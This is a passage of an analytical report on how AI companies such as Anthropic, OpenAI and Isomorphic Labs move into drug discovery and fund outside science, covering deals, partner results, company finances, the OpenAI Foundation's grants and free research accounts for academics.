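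Many drugs fail in phase 2 because they act on the wrong target. The drug does what its designers intended, but patients get no better. Vas Narasimhan, who joined Anthropic's board while running Novartis, acknowledges that AI has not solved this problem. Even so, he estimates that AI could raise the industry's success rate from about 8% to 16% and cut the time to approval from roughly 12 years to seven or eight, MedCity News reports. Doubling the success rate would probably require much better choices of target.

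His estimate of the time saved is ambitious too. By his own account, experiments in cells, animals and people take up about 60% of the 12 years, and AI can do little to speed them up. Those experiments last just over seven years, so AI would have to eliminate nearly all of the remaining time. Chris Boerner, who runs the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, was more cautious and warned against overselling what AI can do in the near term. Even so, his company agreed in May 2026 to give Claude to more than 30,000 employees, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

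### Isomorphic Labs designs its own drugs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn DeepMind's research on proteins into medicines. Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist, but it doesn't show which of many possible molecules is worth making. Isomorphic's private system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, according to MoveTheNeedle.news's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Chemists can then make and test only the most promising molecules. The system handles both small molecules, the kind found in most pills, and larger biological drugs.

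Isomorphic raised $5 billion on 17 November 2026. It had already raised $600 million in March 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, bringing the total for the three rounds to $7.7 billion. The investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the latest round, and two existing investors, Alphabet and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, also took part. Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation.

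None of Isomorphic Labs' drugs had entered human trials by then. In its announcement, the company reported positive results from its own early work on cancer and immune diseases and from work with partners, and Hassabis said the money would help drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). The company is also building the organisation it will need to run trials and looking for partners to help it understand how diseases work. Those partnerships matter because IsoDDE is mainly good at designing molecules for a known target, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if the target is wrong.

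At Deloitte's average cost, $7.7 billion would pay for about three drugs. Isomorphic's investors must therefore expect it to do far better than the average drug company, or expect other companies to share the cost. It already works with Eli Lilly and Novartis, and it signed a research deal with Merck two days after announcing the $5 billion. If one of its own drugs succeeds, Isomorphic will hold the patent and can keep much of the profit. It can therefore capture more of the value of its research than a company that only sells software, but it may have to wait many years for the money.

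Setting up a separate company lets outside investors help fund the work during that wait. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, appears to have made the same choice. Liu cites reports that it spun off its drug-design business, Anew Labs, which then raised about $290 million.

### OpenAI sells reasoning and project management

OpenAI mainly leaves drug development to its customers. It offers them tools such as GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly, Moderna and Sanofi have agreements with OpenAI to use its technology in their research and development.

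OpenAI extended this business from scientific questions to managing drug projects when it bought Orchestra Bio in October. It did not disclose the price. It is combining Orchestra's staff and software with Rosalind, now the name for its whole set of life-science tools. Tracking experiments and delays matters because a drug project can involve many laboratories and contractors, and a late batch of the drug can leave a trial with nothing to give its patients.

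A drug company can tell within months whether such a tool saves time, but it may need ten years to find out whether an AI-designed molecule is a good medicine. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) makes a similar point about the early gains that AI companies' partners have reported. Large drug companies can act on those gains first because they don't need trial results to confirm them.

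However, OpenAI's customers can easily buy from someone else. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, for example, also use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Project software may help OpenAI keep customers, because changing supplier is harder once a company relies on a system for its project schedules and records. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for the purchase, but it is a common reason in business software.

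### Anthropic moved from tools to its own drugs

Anthropic also began by selling tools. When it introduced Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, it showed how a scientist could compare two dosing plans and produce a report for regulators in minutes instead of days. But Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads its biology work, said that AI could not speed up clinical trials, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

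Anthropic then started bringing in drug researchers. It bought Coefficient Bio in April 2026. John Jumper, one of AlphaFold's developers, left DeepMind for Anthropic, according to The Decoder. In June, when it launched its Claude Science workbench, Anthropic announced that it would develop drugs itself, starting with rare and neglected diseases.

Anthropic's executives gave a commercial reason as well as a charitable one for choosing unprofitable diseases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) reports that they said the choice avoids direct competition with the drug companies that buy Claude. The choice is weaker evidence of a purely charitable motive than it first seems, because a supplier that wanted to learn its customers' business without upsetting them might choose the same diseases.

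In September 2026, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed to Reuters that Anthropic had built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). Robots controlled by Claude will do some of the work and outside partners will do some of the rest, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically". It may well do more general biology, though Anthropic has not said which projects it will pursue.

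Anthropic developed the Model Hardware Standard, a common set of rules for connecting laboratory machines, so that Claude could operate them. Normally, a researcher has to write separate instructions to make instruments from different manufacturers work in the right order. In a test with the drug company Genentech, scientists used the standard to link a pipetting robot, a robotic arm and measuring instruments into a system that automatically measured protein concentrations, one of the many routine tasks laboratories do.

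Anthropic's first known drug candidates came from Mithril Medicine. Huxiu dates Anthropic's purchase of the company to July, and Ellis-Taitt and 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, both confirm this. Anthropic disclosed the purchase in a post on 27 October, and some coverage of the post implies that the deal had just happened. Anthropic has not disclosed the price.

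Cody Tranbarger, Mithril's founder, was its only full-time employee. He had money from the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, part-time scientific advisers, and contracts with 11 outside laboratories to do the experiments. Claude helped him plan experiments, organise data, track contracts and write emails. He went from an idea to a first positive result in mice in less than 18 months. Tranbarger calls this way of working "Pipeline-in-a-Person". He now runs the same projects inside Anthropic, and more are planned.

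The two diseases are LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy and a group of disorders called alpha-dystroglycanopathies. Both weaken the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Mithril's proposed drug is an antibody that attaches to the muscle cell at one end and the surrounding tissue at the other, linking them.

In the first mouse experiment, on LAMA2 disease, mice given the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one in the highest-dose group. The greater strength is encouraging, but the gap in deaths is weak evidence of a benefit. If the treated group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the drug's favour about one time in seven.

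Rare genetic diseases offer a newcomer one scientific advantage. Doctors usually know which faulty gene causes the disease, so the newcomer is less likely to choose the wrong target. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization found that drugs for rare diseases succeeded about twice as often as the average candidate. If Anthropic's drugs do well, part of the reason may be the choice of disease rather than Claude.

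Anthropic now combines the other two companies' approaches. Like OpenAI, it sells tools to drug companies, which pay when their drugs fail. Like Isomorphic, it will also pay when its own drugs fail, though so far on a much smaller scale.

### What Anthropic's partners reported

The post of 27 October also described work with six organisations that develop or finance drugs. The most detailed account of the numbers is in 龙's article *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, on a Chinese financial news site.

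| Partner | Task | Reported result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesign a genetic instruction for CAR-T, a therapy that alters immune cells to attack cancer | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard one. Cells made about ten times as many receptors and killed tumour cells more efficiently | Whether the cells work safely against solid tumours in patients |
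| Divergence Labs | Design antibodies that remove IgE, a molecule involved in food allergies, from immune cells | About 35,000 designs in a month. Early screening found 3 that bind IgE and 20 that remove it from cells, 3 of them better than the standard drug | Whether a finished drug protects people with allergies |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improve candidate molecules | About 1,010 variants tested in ten weeks. The best bound more than ten times as tightly, one became stable at temperatures 18°C higher, and another clumped over 100 times more slowly | Safety and effect in patients |
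| Enveda | Check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents | Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and flagged 7 more. Review time fell from 25.9 hours to 2.8 | Whether it does as well on other documents |
| The Column Group | Judge which drug targets are worth pursuing | 45 pairs of targets and diseases assessed | Whether the judgments are right |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Analyse trial plans and estimate their chance of success | A complete first analysis from one prompt, in place of several days' work | Whether the estimates are accurate |

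The first three projects measured how molecules and cells behave in a laboratory. Better binding and stability are real improvements that a drug needs, but a molecule can have both and still do nothing for the patient. Liu notes that such results cannot show that AI raises the success rate in trials. Most of the projects have not reached human trials.

It is also hard to tell how much Claude contributed. The scientists compared new molecules with older ones, which shows that the molecules improved. To show that Claude was responsible, they would need to compare their progress with that of a similar team working without it. BigHat already combined AI with an automated laboratory, so it would presumably have improved its molecules anyway. Claude's clearest contribution there came partway through, when it re-examined the raw data with the researchers and they changed what they measured and how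 they ran the experiments.

Divergence's 35,000 designs mainly show how easy designing has become. The 23 antibodies that did something useful in the laboratory are a better measure of progress.

Enveda did compare Claude with people doing the same job, and its result is the most convincing of the six. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so the saving matters. The 2.8 hours include the time people spent checking Claude's work. But the test had only 11 known problems, and a system that misses one problem in ten would still find all 11 about a third of the time. Enveda also reported that Claude drafted a regulatory document in four hours, compared with the usual three months or so. Those three months may include meetings, waiting and revision as well as writing, so the real saving is probably smaller than that.

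The projects that could do most to reduce failures have the least evidence behind them. The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a drug company called Pleiades that will use Claude to help choose targets. Bristol Myers Squibb is using Claude to estimate whether trials will succeed. Both are working on the expensive part of the problem, but so far they have reported only that Claude can produce an assessment quickly.

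Nobody will know for years whether those assessments are good. Testing Claude on old trials would be quicker, but its training data may include the results. A fairer test would be to record its predictions for trials now under way and compare them with the outcomes. Bristol Myers Squibb and Anthropic plan to expand their work in 2027 and look at whether AI can improve success rates in early development.

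### Do large drug companies have the advantage?

AI companies are now good at designing molecules, which may make the remaining steps, such as making and testing them, more valuable. In Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), an unreleased Claude model designed small proteins to attach to scorpion toxins. Anthropic wrote the model's one prompt and four follow-ups with Citrini Research, an investment research firm. Professional laboratories still had to make and test the 211 designs. If financial analysts can help direct protein design, design skill alone will not give a company much advantage for long.

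The scarce things are experimental data and the ability to run trials, and large drug companies have far more of both. XtalPi's representative told Liu that predicting molecules on a computer is no longer what holds the industry back. Companies still have to make the molecules and test them, and the representative thought it unrealistic for AI companies to build everything they would need for that. (XtalPi competes in this market, so it has a reason to think so.)

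Drug companies have also found ways to use their data without giving it to a frontier AI developer. In October 2025, BioWorld reported that several of them were pooling private data to train a shared model. Each contributed several thousand laboratory measurements of how proteins and potential drugs fit together. An AI company cannot get such data from the internet and would need a long time to produce as much itself.

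Trials are even harder to replace. A company needs hospitals, willing patients, doctors, a supply of the drug and people who know what regulators require. It also needs enough money to survive several failures. Better software can help plan a trial, but patients still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works.

The big drug companies can also choose among suppliers. Eli Lilly works with OpenAI and Isomorphic as well as Anthropic. In 2026 it also agreed to a deal worth up to $2.75 billion with Insilico Medicine, a specialist in AI drug design. As long as several AI companies offer similar help, none of them can charge Lilly a large share of a new drug's value.

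Anthropic has responded by seeking first-hand experience, for which "there's no substitute", as it tells drug developers in AI Magazine's *Anthropic*. Its wet lab can produce data that no competitor has, and its six partnerships let it see how Claude performs on other companies' private problems. Neither is likely to provide as much data as a large drug company's archive, but Anthropic may not need that much, because a few hundred well-chosen experiments can reveal where a model goes wrong, even if they are too few to train it on.

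Mithril offers a second answer, which is to rent whatever a company does not own. Tranbarger had no laboratory but got a drug candidate as far as mice with the help of 11 outside laboratories. This is good evidence that a newcomer can do early research without building the "complete" system that XtalPi's representative had in mind, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for clinical trials. Companies can hire contractors to run trials too, but trials cost far more, and hiring contractors does not make patients respond sooner.

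For now, the drug companies' advantage looks modest in early research and large in human trials. But Isomorphic has $7.7 billion, enough to build its own trial organisation and withstand a few failed drugs.

The AI companies also have to be careful not to frighten their customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* suggests that Anthropic could come to compete with drug makers, but says it is too early to be sure. Anthropic told Reuters that it is not "competing with pharma and biotech companies". Deutscher takes this to mean that Anthropic may license its discoveries to drug companies, which would then pay for the later trials and sell the drugs. Anthropic would avoid paying for the most expensive stage but get a smaller share of the profit.

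A bolder option is to buy a drug company. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier AI developer to buy one in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. The buyer would get data, laboratories and experienced trial staff all at once. But it would also start competing openly with the drug companies that pay for its models, and they could switch to another developer.

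## How do they divide money and computing power between internal and external research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish a budget for science, so outsiders must infer the split between internal and external research from company accounts, deals and grant announcements. These sources suggest that the companies tend to do computing-heavy science themselves and pay others for what computing cannot provide, such as access to patients, tissue samples and laboratory measurements.

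### Is there any money to spare?

Surplus capital is money or computing capacity beyond what a company needs for its current products and next models. Anthropic has a great deal of it, judging by its bank balance. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and had $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a figure of $146.6 billion for 30 September 2026, including an available credit line. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that went to the company, because existing shareholders planned to sell only about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The September figure and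 the share sale add up to about $228 billion before fees.

But Anthropic has already promised to spend almost four times as much. Its purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing over roughly two decades (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Most of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can cut their use or leave at short notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

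The total is less alarming than it sounds, because spread evenly over 20 years it would cost about $45 billion a year, and Anthropic already sells $17 billion worth of services a quarter. However, the payments are unlikely to be even, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. Whether it has a surplus depends on how far ahead one looks. It can easily afford every science programme it has announced, but much of its cash is a reserve for future bills that it must pay even if customers leave.

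Alphabet and Meta look poorer than Anthropic when measured by free cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. Anthropic's was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, after it spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other equipment (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's also turned negative that quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

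This comparison makes Anthropic look better off relative to Alphabet than it is. Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the same quarter, and its cash ran out because it buys its data centres. Anthropic has mostly rented, so it pays later. Some of the building work affects both companies' finances, since Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud service.

Neither Alphabet nor Meta is short of money for science. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities, and a $100 million research grant would be about 0.2% of Alphabet's capital spending for the quarter. But Alphabet now relies partly on new investment. It raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, so it has to keep persuading investors that it spends well. Research with no product in view is harder to defend to them than it was when search advertising paid for everything.

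### Why chips matter more than cash

Anthropic's third-quarter spending is the best sign that computing power is scarcer than money. Rijo reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in those three months on computing booked at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. It would not have done that if it had idle chips. More money can't relieve the shortage quickly, because suppliers must first make the chips, build data centres and connect them to enough electricity.

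When a company uses chips for science, the opportunity cost is what those chips could otherwise have done, mainly serving customers or developing the next model. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026. Its revenue was about $16.3 billion, or nearly $7 for each dollar spent on serving customers. If Anthropic moved $1 million of the computing that serves customers to a chemistry problem and had to turn customers away, it could lose almost $7 million in sales. Taking the chips from model development would lose no sales this year but might delay the next model. Anthropic could also rent replacements at the higher short-term price. As long as there are chips to rent, that price is a sensible estimate of what the chemistry costs.

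These are averages, and some computing costs much less to give away. Demand rises and falls through the day, so a scientist's question at three in the morning may use a chip that would otherwise be idle. However, a company can also run experiments on new models when demand is low, so it rarely has many idle chips for long.

Each chip that goes to biology may also delay AI research more than it used to, if AI research now helps to speed itself up. Anthropic says in its amended prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, a threshold in its safety policy.

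Scientific research costs an AI company least when it also improves the company's models. Mathematics research can do this and needs little besides chips. Studying brain cells requires tissue and instruments, which more chips cannot replace. A company therefore has good reason to do mathematics itself and pay outsiders for biological measurements, which is roughly how OpenAI and its affiliated foundation have divided the work.

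Companies can pay in shares instead of cash or computing power, as Anthropic did for Coefficient Bio. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a slightly smaller part of the company.

### Six ways to pay for research

| Route | Example | Who controls the work | Who owns the results | How the company can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Anthropic's biology laboratory | The company | The company | At once, by moving or dismissing staff |
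| Acquisition | Coefficient Bio | The company | The company | At once, though it cannot recover the price |
| Separately financed spin-out | Isomorphic Labs | The spin-out's managers and board, often with a strong say for the parent | The spin-out | By refusing more money, though other investors can carry on |
| Venture stake | OpenAI's investment in Chai Discovery, an AI drug-design start-up | The start-up's founders and board | The start-up | By not investing again, or by selling its shares |
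| Grant | Cash for a university laboratory | The grantee, within the agreed purpose | Usually the grantee, though the contract may say otherwise | By not renewing |
| Affiliated foundation | OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board and, day to day, its grantees | Usually the grantees | It cannot take back the foundation's assets |

The more control a company keeps over research, the more easily it can generally end the work. An internal team can use unreleased models and change direction quickly, but it depends on continued support from a single company's management. An acquisition gives the company the same control and a group of people who already work well together, but the company loses most of what it paid for if they leave.

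A spin-out suits research that needs a lot of money for a long time. Isomorphic has raised billions of dollars, and its other investors would have good reason to keep it going if Alphabet lost interest. In return, Alphabet gives up part of the profit. A venture stake costs much less. It lets the AI company learn how a field is developing and invest more or try to buy the start-up later, but the company cannot tell the founders what to study.

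Grants vary a good deal in how much freedom they give recipients. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a fund for community groups that gives $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which may use any company's AI products or none. These are not scientific grants, but they show that a funder linked to an AI company can give money without requiring anyone to use that company's products. A research grant usually funds a defined project, often in instalments that depend on progress, so the funder can stop paying partway through.

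Anthropic also has an unusual programme that matches its employees' charitable donations. It led to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026, far more than any scientific grant from an AI company described here. Employees choose the causes, so some of the money may well reach scientists, but Anthropic does not allocate it according to a research plan.

### The OpenAI Foundation

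OpenAI has the largest experiment with the foundation route. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a business to raise money. The nonprofit is still the parent organisation that governs the company, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant* (2026). When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

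Formally, the foundation controls the company. OpenAI's managers cannot end a foundation grant to save money, and the foundation must use its assets for charitable purposes. In practice, however, the two are closely connected. Nearly the same people sat on both boards at the time of the reorganisation, and Anna Makanju, who leads the foundation's work with civil society, was previously a vice president at OpenAI, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation has also appointed people from outside OpenAI, such as Jacob Trefethen, who leads its life-science work and used to run science funding at the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy.

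The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants for the year, as the start of a $25 billion commitment, according to Almeida (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*. This is a huge increase, but $1 billion is still less than 1% of the stake's value in 2025, and at that pace the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. (American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which here would be $6.5 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its accounts as a public charity, a category that the rule does not cover.)

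Most of the foundation's wealth is OpenAI stock, so its grants are less secure than its legal independence suggests. If investors lost faith in AI, its stake would lose value just as OpenAI was looking for research to cut. A foundation with more varied investments would be a steadier source of money for scientists.

The foundation's first science programme began in April 2026 with more than $100 million for six research institutions working on Alzheimer's disease. Trefethen's *AI for Alzheimer's* begins its case for choosing this disease by noting that, over recent decades, people of any given age have become less likely to die of heart disease, infections and some cancers, but Alzheimer's has resisted treatment. Companies and universities have tested more than 100 drugs for it in trials since 2000, and almost all failed or had unwanted side effects.

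Trefethen also thinks the disease suits AI because it seems to have many interacting causes, including genes, inflammation and misfolded proteins, which build up over decades. AI can search for patterns across all of these at once. That hope is reasonable, but a model also needs data that capture the causes, and the brain is hard to measure.

The programme has five parts, and much of its money has to go on measuring things:

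- Mapping the causes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, will expose small laboratory-grown models of brain tissue to different combinations of genetic and environmental risks. The results will train an AI model, which will suggest the next experiments.
- Designing drugs with AI and testing them in cells, tissues and animals. The collaborators include the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, led by the Nobel laureate David Baker.
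- Paying for open data on how drugs act and how the disease develops.
- Finding better biomarkers, meaning signs in the blood or elsewhere that doctors can measure. These could show much sooner whether a drug is working.
- Testing treatments that are no longer under patent, including a shingles vaccine, and making better use of anonymised patient records.

The last part is the clearest use of charitable money. If an old vaccine turns out to protect against dementia, any manufacturer can sell it, so none can expect to recover the cost of a large trial, even though the value to society could be enormous. This work also needs very little AI. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* welcomes the grants partly for this reason, as a reminder that paying people to do medical research speeds it up.

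In September 2026 the foundation added a second science programme, with more than $125 million for public health data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies the programme on the grounds that some datasets would be very valuable to the public, but no single institution gains enough from them to pay for them. This is almost exactly Richard Nelson's argument.

Mahajan and Trefethen look for data that are "connected", "scarce" or "direct", and expect most of the datasets they fund to have one or two of these properties. Connected data follow a biological process through several steps, whereas most datasets record only one. The foundation also wants researchers everywhere to be able to use the data, with patients' privacy protected.

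The largest grant with a published figure gives the University of North Carolina $40 million to measure proteins on the surface of hundreds of tumours and test how strongly patients' immune systems react. Some experimental cancer vaccines teach a patient's immune system to recognise such proteins on their own tumour. Researchers usually predict the proteins from the tumour's genes, because measuring them on the cell is difficult and expensive. Other scientists can use the university's results to train and check their own models.

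Another grantee, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs. These files contain animal safety results, manufacturing details and correspondence with the regulator, and companies normally keep them private. Publishing them can help other drug developers avoid repeating the same failures. But the project depends on companies agreeing to hand the files over, which is presumably why the foundation calls it a test.

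A third grantee, OpenADMET, will measure how the body absorbs and distributes potential drugs, and run competitions in which researchers predict results they have not seen. AlphaFold2 similarly trained on a public archive of protein structures and proved its accuracy by winning a blind contest. Mahajan and Trefethen say drug candidates often fail because properties such as absorption and distribution are hard to predict. That may be a little out of date, since Ismail Kola and John Landis found in 2004 that poor absorption and related problems caused about 40% of failures in 1991 but around 10% in 2000. Toxicity, which the T in OpenADMET stands for, has remained a common reason for failure.

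OpenAI stands to gain from better public data, which make the AI tools it sells to biologists more useful. But Anthropic, DeepMind and everyone else can use the same data. A company seeking only its own advantage would prefer data that its rivals lack, and would get them through its own laboratory or an exclusive contract. The choice to publish is therefore fairly good evidence that the foundation is deliberately paying for spillovers.

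AI companies also pay for research outside the natural sciences, mainly on AI safety and AI's economic effects. AI resilience, which includes technical work on reducing AI's risks, is another of the OpenAI Foundation's priority programmes, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026. In 2025 Anthropic began offering economists grants of up to $50,000 to study AI's effect on work. The sums are small because such research needs no wet lab, but safety research can need a lot of chips. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to give a new internal safety team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. It broke up the team in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

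### Why back so many projects at once?

Arrow pointed out that a large company can in effect insure itself by running many small projects. For example, if a company pays for ten independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The company therefore has about a 40% chance of at least one success.

Projects that rely on the same AI model are not independent, because a weakness in the model can cause them all to fail. In each row of the next table, every project still has a 5% chance of success overall, but the rows differ in how much success depends on the model being good enough for the job.

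| Invented assumption | Chance of at least one success in ten |
|---|---|
| The projects are independent | 40% |
| The model has a 50% chance of being good enough, and each project then has a 10% chance | 33% |
| The model has a 10% chance of being good enough, and each project then has a 50% chance | 10% |

Every row averages half a success per ten projects, but the spread differs. In the last row, the company usually gets nothing, but gets about five successes if the model works. A company that believes strongly in its own model may accept that bet. One that wants steady results should also fund work that does not depend on the model, and outside grants are an easy way to do that. For example, the shingles vaccine trial could succeed even if every AI system in the Alzheimer's programme fell short.

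Funding more projects does not make them profitable if each one loses money on average. If each of the ten costs $10 million, the company spends $100 million for an average of half a success, so a success must be worth at least $200 million for the company to break even, however many projects it runs. A broad portfolio can still make sense because it raises the chance of getting at least one success. One striking discovery may be enough to win over customers or recruits, and a second may add much less.

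The company can also stop projects early. Suppose it spends $2 million on each project, sees that six are hopeless, and spends the remaining $8 million per project only on the other four. The total falls from $100 million to $52 million. If it never drops a project that would have succeeded, its chance of a success is unchanged and it now breaks even at $104 million. Real managers will make mistakes, so the saving would be smaller. The saving also depends on being able to stop a project, which favours internal teams and grants paid in instalments. Scientists who receive the money may like this less, because basic research often looks hopeless early on.

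### What happened when Meta stopped

The best-documented case of withdrawal is Meta's protein team. In the early 2020s, about a dozen scientists at Meta built a family of language models called ESM, which learned from the strings of letters that represent proteins instead of from ordinary text. A related program, ESMFold, used what ESM had learned to predict proteins' shapes much faster than earlier systems. In November 2022 the team published an atlas of more than 600 million predicted shapes, mostly for proteins from microbes that scientists knew little about.

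The predictions took about two weeks on roughly 2,000 chips, or some 670,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, they would have cost about $1.3 million, which is very little for a company like Meta to spend on a large scientific resource.

Meta broke up the team in spring 2023, despite its low cost. The journal Science had published the team's main paper that March, in the same week that Meta announced 10,000 job cuts in what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a "year of efficiency". The Financial Times, which reported the closure in August, described it as part of a shift towards AI that could make money.

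Meta had the money to continue the team's work. It had made a profit of $23 billion in 2022, though its sales had fallen slightly and its share price had collapsed. But it sold advertising and had no product that a protein model could improve, so it had little to lose by stopping.

The work continued with outside funding. Alexander Rives, who had led the team, founded a company called EvolutionaryScale with several former colleagues. In 2024 it announced $142 million from investors, including Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and a larger model, which it had used to design a new fluorescent protein. In November 2025 the team joined Biohub, a research organisation that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, fund. It was much the same group that Zuckerberg's company had let go two and a half years earlier.

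Outside biologists could keep using the ESM models after the team had gone, because Meta had released them under a licence that lets anyone copy and use them. The atlas was more at risk, since somebody has to pay to keep a database of that size online. The new company shared less than Meta had, offering its largest model only through its own service.

Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason to keep funding science than Meta had, because drug companies already pay for their models. This gives more protection to research that helps those customers than to research on mathematics or rare diseases. A bad year would also affect them differently from Meta. Anthropic must pay for most of its computing whether or not it has customers, so a fall in demand would leave it with spare chips but short of cash. It might then find it easier to offer scientists free computing, while wet labs and cash grants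 would be among the first things it could cut.

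## What do universities and public laboratories give and receive?

AI companies mostly offer universities and public laboratories free computing. Some scientists get free or cheap accounts, while others get usage credits, which pay for a set amount of work by a company's models. A few institutions also get help from the company's engineers. Cash is rarer, apart from the OpenAI Foundation's grants. In exchange, the companies learn how experts use their models and gain users who may one day pay.

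### Free and discounted accounts

In August 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 accounts to scientists at universities and nonprofit research institutes, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*. The head of a research group applies and, once Anthropic has verified them, adds the rest of the group. A standard account is free for a year. A premium account, with five times the usage limit, costs $15 a month.

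Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* lists regular prices of $20 and $100 a month. After 12 months, the seats renew at Anthropic's price at that time. If a group does not use its seats for 90 days, Anthropic may move it to standard pricing after emailing the group's administrator. This is reasonable when other scientists want the seats, but it is a problem for groups such as ecologists who spend the summer doing fieldwork.

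In July 2026, OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The company planned to give 100,000 researchers free access through 2027, beginning with 10,000. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. The accounts lasted a year and roughly matched ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, as Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Within two weeks, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, and decided to allocate the first 10,000 seats by lottery.

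By mid-November, 20,000 researchers in 33 countries had joined, and OpenAI doubled its target to 200,000 in *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. It also replaced the lottery with 50,000 first-come, first-served grants. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators.

However, the new accounts provide ChatGPT Plus, which has long cost $20 a month, instead of Pro. At list price, a year of Pro for 100,000 people would be worth $240 million. If the new accounts also last a year, 20,000 Pro accounts and 180,000 Plus accounts would be worth about $91 million. OpenAI has therefore doubled the number of scientists it hopes to reach while cutting the programme's list value by more than half.

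Most scientists may hardly notice the cut. EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* that OpenAI found most pilot participants would have stayed within the Plus limits. The cut will matter more to the heaviest users, who tend to give the models longer jobs. Among researchers in the top fifth of AI use in their field, nearly 7% of requests were for tasks that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for everyone else.

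Anthropic says it does not train its models on the conversations, files or data of research groups on its plan. OpenAI says it does not train on data from its programme "by default", a slightly weaker promise because it allows exceptions.

### Why $50,000 of credits is not $50,000

Accounts are enough for everyday work, but a project that runs a model for weeks needs credits, which pay for using the model through an API. An API lets a laboratory's own software send work to the model, so a research group could have Claude read thousands of papers or check a large set of genetic data without anyone typing each request. Anthropic's AI for Science programme started in May 2025 by offering free credits to researchers, mainly in biology.

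The programme has grown quickly. The first call offered up to $20,000 over six months, according to Nana Bianca's *Anthropic launches a program to support scientific research*. By July 2026 the maximum was $30,000, according to the medical research charity Rosetrees (2026). In August Anthropic raised it to $50,000 per project and invited applications from more fields, including those that need a lot of computing.

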